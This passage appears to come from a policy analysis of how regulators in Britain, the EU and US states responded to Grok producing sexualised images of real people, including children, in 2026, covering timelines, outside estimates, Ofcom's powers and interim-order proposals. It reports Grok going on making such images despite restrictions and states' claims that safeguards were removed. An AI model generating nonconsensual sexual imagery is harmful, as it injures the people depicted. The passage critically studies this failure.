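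People repeated the figure with more certainty than CCDH had given it. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH counted children in revealing clothing, including swimwear, which differs from the legal definition of abuse material. AI Forensics explicitly declined to give a legal assessment. Even the low end of the interval would be appalling, but a regulator that cited "at least 23,000" in a penalty decision would give the company an easy point to attack.

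### Whether the estimates caused the response

The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Date in 2026 | Outside estimates | Steps by X and the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | | X limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users; the European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok |
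| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | | X blocks the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 16 January | | California demands that xAI stop |
| 22 January | Conger and colleagues and CCDH publish their estimates | |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation |

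The two largest estimates came too late to have caused the British and Californian investigations or X's restrictions. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that several countries had already banned Grok by then. The estimates could have influenced the European Commission's formal investigation, which opened four days later, but probably only its timing, because the Commission had been collecting evidence since 8 January.

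There is little sign that the AI Forensics count influenced the response in Britain, although it came early enough to do so. Ofcom (2026) cited "deeply concerning reports" when it announced its investigation, but named no study. Computer Weekly described the count and the investigation in the same article, which shows only that journalists connected them. Ofcom also contacted X on the day AI Forensics published, so it must have either known about the problem already or reacted within hours.

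The evidence that outside findings had influence is better in California. The attorney general's announcement mentioned an analysis in which more than half of 20,000 Grok images from between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, which matches the AI Forensics study. The estimate was one of the stated grounds for the investigation, but perhaps not a necessary one, because the announcement also relied heavily on news reports.

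The authorities most likely acted because anyone could see the images. A few public examples were enough to prove that Grok would make them, so regulators did not have to choose between a company's harm rate and an outsider's, and nobody had to trust the person who reported an image. The estimates were more useful for showing the scale of the problem, which matters for penalties and new laws. The article by Conger and colleagues is among the documents for a House Judiciary Committee hearing in February.

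Most findings about dangerous abilities lack this advantage. A university that finds that a model helps with making a weapon can't safely publish the model's answers, and the public can't judge how dangerous they are. So the speed of the response to Grok is a poor guide to how quickly a regulator would react to such a finding.

As pressure grew, X went beyond its first statement, quoted by TechSpot, which promised action against users who made illegal content. The restriction to paying users on 8 January cut the number of images significantly, and the broader restriction followed within a week. X also said it would block such images of real people where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Under the Belfer study's definition, these changes would count as a response to AI Forensics only if X had explicitly credited its work.

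The fix was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could make sexual images in private. This remaining part of the problem is the hardest to measure because nobody outside the company can count those images.

### Where the cases stand

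Ofcom called X's January restrictions a welcome development but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

By 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had begun deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has to issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before making a final one.

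Ofcom (2026) explained in a February update that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers what users share with one another or find through a search, and an image that a chatbot makes for one person is neither. Ofcom could still check whether the service kept children away from pornography. But even if outsiders had measured the standalone service perfectly, no British regulator would have had the power under this Act to stop it making the illegal images.

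The public may not learn everything that regulators find out. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information the week after it opened its investigation, and X can face a fine for an inaccurate or incomplete answer. But when someone asked to see X's response to Ofcom's enquiries, Ofcom refused, citing an absolute exemption in freedom of information law. The refusal supports one of the doubts about the Belfer figures, since a company may have answered a regulator in detail without leaving any public record.

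The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December. A new EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect the same week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. It may have needed both, because the Digital Services Act reaches Grok through X, a very large platform, but a small undressing app isn't part of such a platform.

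The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November, ten months after the uproar, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the states accuse Musk's companies of removing safeguards from Grok and rely on consumer-protection law. The states are asking for penalties and court orders to stop the practices.

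These delays are normal for penalties, which need strong evidence and a fair hearing. The harder problem is what a regulator can do in the meantime. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explains that Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order that disrupts a company's business, for example by blocking its site. But Ofcom must first show that the company is probably breaking the law, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests allowing an interim order when the matter is urgent, the public faces serious harm and Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach. He also raises the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a company to take temporary steps in urgent cases.

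The threshold rule supports a lower standard for temporary steps, provided they are short and easy to reverse. Suppose switching off one image-editing feature for a month would cost a company £2 million and avert £10 million of harm if the suspected breach is real. Ordering this would be worthwhile if the probability of a breach were above 20%. At present, Ofcom would have to wait until it could show that a breach was likely, but Grok posted its 4.4 million images in nine days.
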